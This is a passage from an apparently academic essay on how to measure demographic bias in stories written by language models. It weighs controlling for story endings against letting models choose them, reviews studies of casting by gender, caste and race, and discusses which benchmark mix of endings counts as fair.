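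| Nguyen and colleagues | The same roles and the helper's nationality | Open |
| Cheng and colleagues | Race and gender | Open in the stories, no plot in the descriptions |
| Bombieri and colleagues | Disability or no mention of it | Posts that need no ending |
| Park and colleagues | One success and one failure in the church scenario | Fixed, but the model chose who failed |

A study that fixes both the identity and the ending could have coders answer these questions about each story:

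| Feature | Question for the coder |
|---|---|
| Decisive step | Who does the thing that settles the outcome? |
| Help | Who helps, and did the character ask for it? |
| Control | Who makes the main decisions? |
| Surprise | Does anyone treat the result as unusual for this kind of person? |
| Cause | What reason does the story give for the success or failure? |
| Credit | Whom does the story thank, praise or blame? |

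The same feature can mean different things after success and after failure. A grandson's help may take credit away from a character who passes an exam, but may make a character who fails look less capable because she failed even with support.

Such a study would need more stories than *Despite her age* had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 57% and 46%, it would need about 320 independent stories per group for each ending. The researchers should also choose in advance one or two of the six features as the main measures.

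Surprise will probably be the hardest feature to judge. Coders can check for it by changing the identity in the sentence and reading it again. "Despite her age, Maya was eager to make a change" sounds odd if Maya is 25, which exposes the assumption about Margaret. "Despite her fear of exams" works equally well for both women, so it would not count as surprise about age. Automatic coders may struggle with all six features. When Park and colleagues tried an automatic judge on the images from commercial models, it matched the human label only 69.5% of the time, even though it only had to decide which person the trait or event applied to.

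## When the ending is itself part of the portrayal

Suppose a model makes 70-year-olds fail their language course in 60% of its stories about them and 25-year-olds in 20%, but describes failure the same way at both ages. A researcher who specifies the endings so that half of each group fails will find no difference, because the bias is in how often the model chooses each ending. People who ask the model for stories about language students without specifying the ending will still read about old people failing three times as often as young people.

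The main objection to controlling for outcome is that the ending is a mediator, so holding it fixed excludes the part of the total difference between groups that arises through the ending. Labour economists face a similar problem when they compare the pay of women and men with the same job title, because that comparison leaves out any discrimination in promotion.

A prompt that specifies the situation can also leave little room for differences in the description. Dolunay and Arpalıklı acknowledge that some situations in their study of migrants suggested agency, belonging or care so strongly that nearly every text may have mentioned that theme, whatever the migrant's gender.

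How much the objection matters in practice depends on whether models give some groups worse endings. There is better evidence for unequal roles and hardships than for unequal endings, which researchers have seldom counted.

### Hardship in stories about sexual and gender minorities

Ostrow and Lopez compared seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, bisexuals, gay men, lesbians and heterosexuals. They used GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2 model. Two of their five prompts asked for a story or a story character, and the other three asked for a description of a person. They ran each prompt five times and report 50 texts per group, but don't explain how those runs add up to 50.

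Ostrow and Lopez conclude that the models portray bisexual and nonbinary people more negatively, with a focus on hardship. In one text, "whispers and sideways glances" follow a nonbinary character. In another, villagers condemn a bisexual character as a deviant and a threat to their morals. They also report that words about struggle were frequent for nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters, but give no counts.

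Their word lists support this only in part. They ranked words by how much more likely each was in texts about a group than in texts overall, which is the same calculation as lift. The top five words for nonbinary characters include "challenges" in Llama's texts and "expectations" in Gemini's. For bisexual characters, none of the 15 top words from the three models refers to hardship, and several are cheerful, such as "vibrant", "laughter" and "playful". The claim about bisexual characters therefore rests mostly on the researchers' reading of the texts.

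They did not record how the stories ended. The villagers may well accept the bisexual character at the end. If so, a comparison of stories with happy endings would still show the hardship, because it comes earlier. Controlling for the ending hides hardship only to the extent that hardship leads to a worse ending.

### Plans and feelings in South African stories

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, each paired with 12 names common in different South African communities. In one opening, the character gets out of bed. In the other, the character collects their matric certificate, the country's school-leaving qualification, and looks forward to telling the family. Each chatbot wrote one story for every combination of opening and name, for a total of 96 stories.

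Stories about men tended to end with plans, while stories about women and characters with ambiguous names tended to end with feelings and family. In a ChatGPT story, Jacobus imagines working on solar projects in five years and running his own company in ten. In a Grok story, Jean has earned three distinctions but promises to stay at "this same table, annoying you all just like always". McKenna and Tshuma also found that characters with Black African names often lived in townships and worried about money, while Afrikaner characters had university places and bursaries waiting for them.

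Every character in the certificate stories has passed the exam. A coder who looked only at the exam result would record the same outcome for a student with an engineering bursary and one with no plans beyond the family kitchen. This control is too coarse because it holds the exam result constant but not what the success leads to.

The study is exploratory and gives no counts, and its names don't separate race from gender. All three Afrikaner names belong to men, so the contrast between Schalk, who plans his engineering degree, and Nompilo, who thinks about a former lover, could reflect race or gender. Some contrasts also seem to compare stories with different openings. Mthokozisi, who whispers an encouragement to himself, has just made his bed, while Schalk is planning a family celebration and his first term at university. A character who has just finished school has more reason to plan the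 coming year than one who has just got up.

### Who gets the role of the struggling student

The largest numbers come from Shieh and colleagues, whose stories about star students and the people they help showed very unequal roles. Each of their 50 scenarios also had a neutral version, which in the school stories featured a student doing well and nobody who needed help. Across both versions of the school stories, Maria was the struggling student in 94% of her 14,494 appearances, compared with 21% each for Sarah and John.

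A researcher who looked only at successful students would compare 914 Marias with 22,624 Sarahs and leave out the other 13,580 Marias. Even if the model described successful Marias and Sarahs identically, readers would still see Maria mostly as someone who needs help.

The direction also depended on the setting. Female characters were generally more likely to be the star student than the struggling one, but at work they were more often the person in need, such as a patient or a new employee. Pooling school and work would have hidden part of both patterns.

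These figures describe roles, and many of the struggling students end up doing well, so specifying a happy ending would leave the unequal roles in place. The inequality would disappear from the results only if the researcher also specified who helps whom, as a tightly matched study might.

Some identity cues change the plot less than this. Rettberg and Wigers got much the same small-town plot for most of the countries they named in their prompts. They didn't count endings, but a model that writes the same plot for every nationality is unlikely to give some nationalities more failures than others.

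### Whom the model casts when the ending is given

Researchers can also reverse the question by specifying the ending or tone and seeing whom the model puts in the story. Masoudian and colleagues did this with StereoBias-Stories, their collection of children's stories. For every story, they requested one or two paragraphs that a three-year-old could understand. For 28,668 stories, they specified nothing else. For the rest, they also requested one, two or six attributes from a list of 25 traits, such as caring and reckless, and three endings: happy, neutral and bad.

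The researchers used psychological literature to label most traits as stereotypically male or female, and they also labelled each one as positive, negative or neutral. They then counted male and female words in each story, using a list of 14,255 names and other gendered terms:

Gap = (male words − female words) / (male words + female words)

The gap is 1 if all the gendered words are male, −1 if they are all female, and 0 if the numbers are equal. Without any attributes, four of the five models had an average gap between 0.39 and 0.47, so their stories were mostly about men and boys. The smallest model was close to balanced, at −0.06.

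Compared with stories without attributes, the shifts mentioned earlier averaged 0.25 towards men on this scale for negative traits stereotyped as male, such as aggressiveness, and 0.10 towards women for positive ones, such as leadership. GPT-4o started from a gap of 0.43, so about 72% of its gendered words were male. The average shifts would raise that share to 84% for the negative traits and lower it to 67% for the positive ones, so even stories with the positive traits would still use mostly male words.

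The comparison with the starting point is flawed because only the prompts with attributes specify that the story should be about humans. Children's stories often feature animals, and Finkley and colleagues found that models make animal characters masculine far more often than feminine. Some of the shift towards women could therefore come from replacing animals with people. This doesn't affect the 0.35 difference between the negative and positive male traits, because both sets of prompts specified humans.

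#### Results by ending

Those figures mainly concern the tone of the traits. Results for the endings appear only in the appendix, which gives the share of stories that moved in the direction of the attribute's label. Masoudian and colleagues had labelled bad endings male and happy endings female in advance, because research suggests that people view women more positively than men. This share averaged 76% for bad endings, the highest of the 24 labelled attributes, and 49% for happy endings.

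Comparing these figures with 50% would not show that only bad endings affected the casting, because 50% is the wrong benchmark for models that favour men to begin with. Suppose every GPT-4o story used only male or only female words. About 72% of its stories without attributes would then use male words, and each of them would count as a move towards men, because its gap of 1 is above the average of 0.43.

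Comparing the two endings with each other avoids this problem. The agreement for happy endings is the share of stories that moved towards women, so subtracting it from 100% gives the share that moved towards men.

| Model | Moved towards men, bad ending | Moved towards men, happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 76% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 67% | 60% |
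| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 68% | 60% |

All five models used more male casts for bad endings than for happy ones. The appendix doesn't specify which stories the figures cover. If they cover the stories with a single attribute, there were a little over 200 per model for each ending. Chance could then explain the differences for the two smallest models, but the differences for the other three are too large.

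The word counts don't show who suffers. A story that ends badly for a boy and a story in which a male villain causes a bad ending for a girl would both contain many male words. The models also didn't always write the ending they were asked for. In the one bad-ending story the paper prints, Lily's ball breaks, her mother glues it together, and "Lily was happy again".

Casting can also be unequal by caste. *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of bias in Indian contexts, gave models negative scenarios and measured how often they chose each identity. For crime, they chose Dalits, who are at the bottom of the traditional caste hierarchy, nearly 70% of the time, and Brahmins, who are at the top, less than 35% of the time. In scenarios about community engagement, the rates were mostly between 30% and 40%.

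#### From casting back to endings

We can't tell how often each group gets a bad ending just from knowing whom a model casts in stories that end badly. Suppose a model makes the protagonist a man in 80% of stories with bad endings and 40% of those with happy endings. Suppose also that the researcher's set has equal numbers of each, while only 5% of stories in ordinary use end badly.

| Share of bad endings overall | Bad endings among men's stories | Bad endings among women's stories | Ratio |
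|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.7% | 5.5 |

The casting is the same in both rows, but the ratio doubles. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad ending for men with the odds for women, stays at 6. Epidemiologists rely on this property in case-control studies, where they recruit sick and healthy people separately, so they can't estimate how common the disease is. Researchers who study casting could report the odds ratio for the same reason.

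The calculation assumes that a model assigns gender to protagonists in the same way whether or not a researcher requested the bad ending. It also leaves out stories in which the protagonist has no clear gender. That hardly mattered for StereoBias-Stories, where only 127 stories had no gendered words, but it would exclude more than half of Finkley and colleagues' animal stories, which had no masculine or feminine character.

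### Reporting endings and descriptions together

Comparing only stories with the same ending is incomplete because it leaves out differences in how often each group gets each ending, but pooling all the stories would again mix those differences with differences in description. The simplest solution is to generate one set of stories in which the model chooses the ending and another in which endings are balanced across groups. Researchers can then report how often each group gets each ending in the first set, alongside the comparison of descriptions in the second.

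The open set has to be fairly large if bad endings are rare. With 500 stories per group and about 5% bad endings, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points. A study of that size could easily miss a difference between one group with 4% bad endings and another with 6%.

Which result deserves more weight depends on the harm the researcher is worried about.

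| Concern | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Readers keep meeting one group in stories of failure | Share of each ending, with endings left open |
| The model belittles or blames one group when it fails | Descriptions at the same ending |
| One group seldom gets to be the expert or the hero | Who gets each role when the prompt leaves identity open |
| A writer who requests a failure gets a softer story for one group | Share of stories that follow the request |

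Shieh and colleagues divide the harms they study into omission, subordination and stereotyping. If the prompt fixes the characters' identities and roles, researchers cannot observe omission or subordination, but stereotyping can still appear in the description.

### Which mix of endings to aim for

A table of endings shows that groups differ, but calling the difference unfair requires some idea of what the mix of endings should be. *Who Should Be Generated?* examines this problem for who appears in a story, and much of its argument also applies to endings.

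The paper opens with six models that each invented 30 chief executives in the United States. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. The right benchmark could be women's share of actual American chief executives (33.0%), their share of the population (49.8%), or an equal split, or there may be no right benchmark. The models overrepresent women by all three benchmarks, but the lowest model's excess is 27 points over an equal split and 44 points over the share among actual chief executives.

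The choice also matters in the paper's main test, which has 51,840 generated texts covering six roles in 12 places. Replacing population shares with equal shares for every category changed the scores for the same texts by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model.

#### Equal shares

"Equal" endings can mean that every group gets the same mix of endings or that every ending is equally common. A model that gives every group happy endings 98% of the time treats the groups equally but writes hardly any failures. A set in which half of each group's stories end in success and half in failure meets both conditions. This is convenient for statistics but doesn't establish how many stories ought to end badly.

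Giving every group the same mix of endings assumes that a character's identity should not affect how the situation turns out. That seems reasonable for an exam or a job interview, but it is harder to defend for a marathon run by a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old, or for a story about discrimination, where the character's identity is part of the plot.

Equal story outcomes across groups also don't guarantee a good portrayal. If models already leave out much of a group's hardship, as in the stories about noncitizens that Liu and colleagues discuss, fewer unhappy endings could make the omission worse.

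#### Human fiction

Published stories show a more realistic overall share of unhappy endings, since human film plots end badly far more often than GPT-4's did. But they are a poor guide to how those endings should be divided between groups, because human authors have stereotypes too.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Cinderella Complex*, analysed 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. They gave every word a happiness score based on whether a language model trained on news articles placed it closer to "happy" or "unhappy". They then tracked the scores of the words around each character's name. Female characters' scores rose more in the presence of male characters than male characters' scores did in the presence of female characters. The pattern held across periods and genres.

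This measures the wording around names, not how the plots ended. But a model that copied human fiction closely would probably also copy this dependence of women's happiness on men. Audience ratings aren't a safe standard either. Films in which the woman's happiness depended more on the man were rated slightly higher, although the whole statistical model explained less than 2% of the variation in ratings.

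Human writing may still be better than model output. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* cites earlier research in which generated descriptions of marginalised groups contained more racial stereotypes than comparable descriptions written by people. One compromise would be to apply the overall share of unhappy endings in human fiction equally to every group.

#### Real frequencies

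Another option is to have characters fail exams or go to prison as often as real members of their group do. This assumes that fiction should reproduce existing inequalities. *Who Should Be Generated?* rejects that assumption for jobs unless the purpose is to simulate the actual workforce. The share of women among chief executives is partly a result of barriers to education, hiring and promotion, and being accurate doesn't make that figure a standard for invented characters. The same reasoning applies to exam failures and prison sentences.

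Comparing failure rates in stories with real ones is also difficult in practice. People tell stories about unusual events, so nobody expects failure to be as common in fiction as in life. Researchers would also struggle to find the real rate for many scenarios, such as 70-year-olds giving up a language course.

Real frequencies are most useful for showing that a disparity can't reflect the world. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star student once. No plausible figure for Latino boys' school results comes near that, so the conclusion is the same whichever target is used, though the choice matters more when the gap is modest.

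#### What users ask for

For estimating what readers will encounter, the best mix is probably the one users request. That mix would have to come from real conversations, so researchers who write their own prompts don't have it. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) found that GPT-4 underrepresented marginalised castes and minority religions in 7,200 stories set in Indian communities, but says that its prompts may differ from typical requests. Dolunay and Arpalıklı give a similar warning about their scenarios.

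Users may also ask for different kinds of stories about different groups. If they often request sad stories about refugees and cheerful ones about tourists, the endings will differ even if the model follows every instruction. Reweighting a balanced set of stories to match those requests would estimate what users see, but it would treat users' preferences as a neutral baseline. A researcher who wants to isolate the model's contribution should compare the groups within each kind of request.

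Forced negative stories are the hardest to relate to ordinary use. Parents are unlikely to ask for a bedtime story in which everything goes wrong, so a bias that appears only in such stories may affect few families. It could affect novelists and screenwriters more, since they may ask for such stories every day.

Researchers could check whether the unhappy stories a model writes on request resemble those it writes when the ending is left open. They would need to generate enough open-ended stories to get, say, 100 unhappy ones per group, then compare the descriptions with those in the balanced set. If 2% of stories end unhappily, that takes about 5,000 stories per group. Without this check, a difference between groups in the requested stories applies most clearly to users who ask for unhappy endings.
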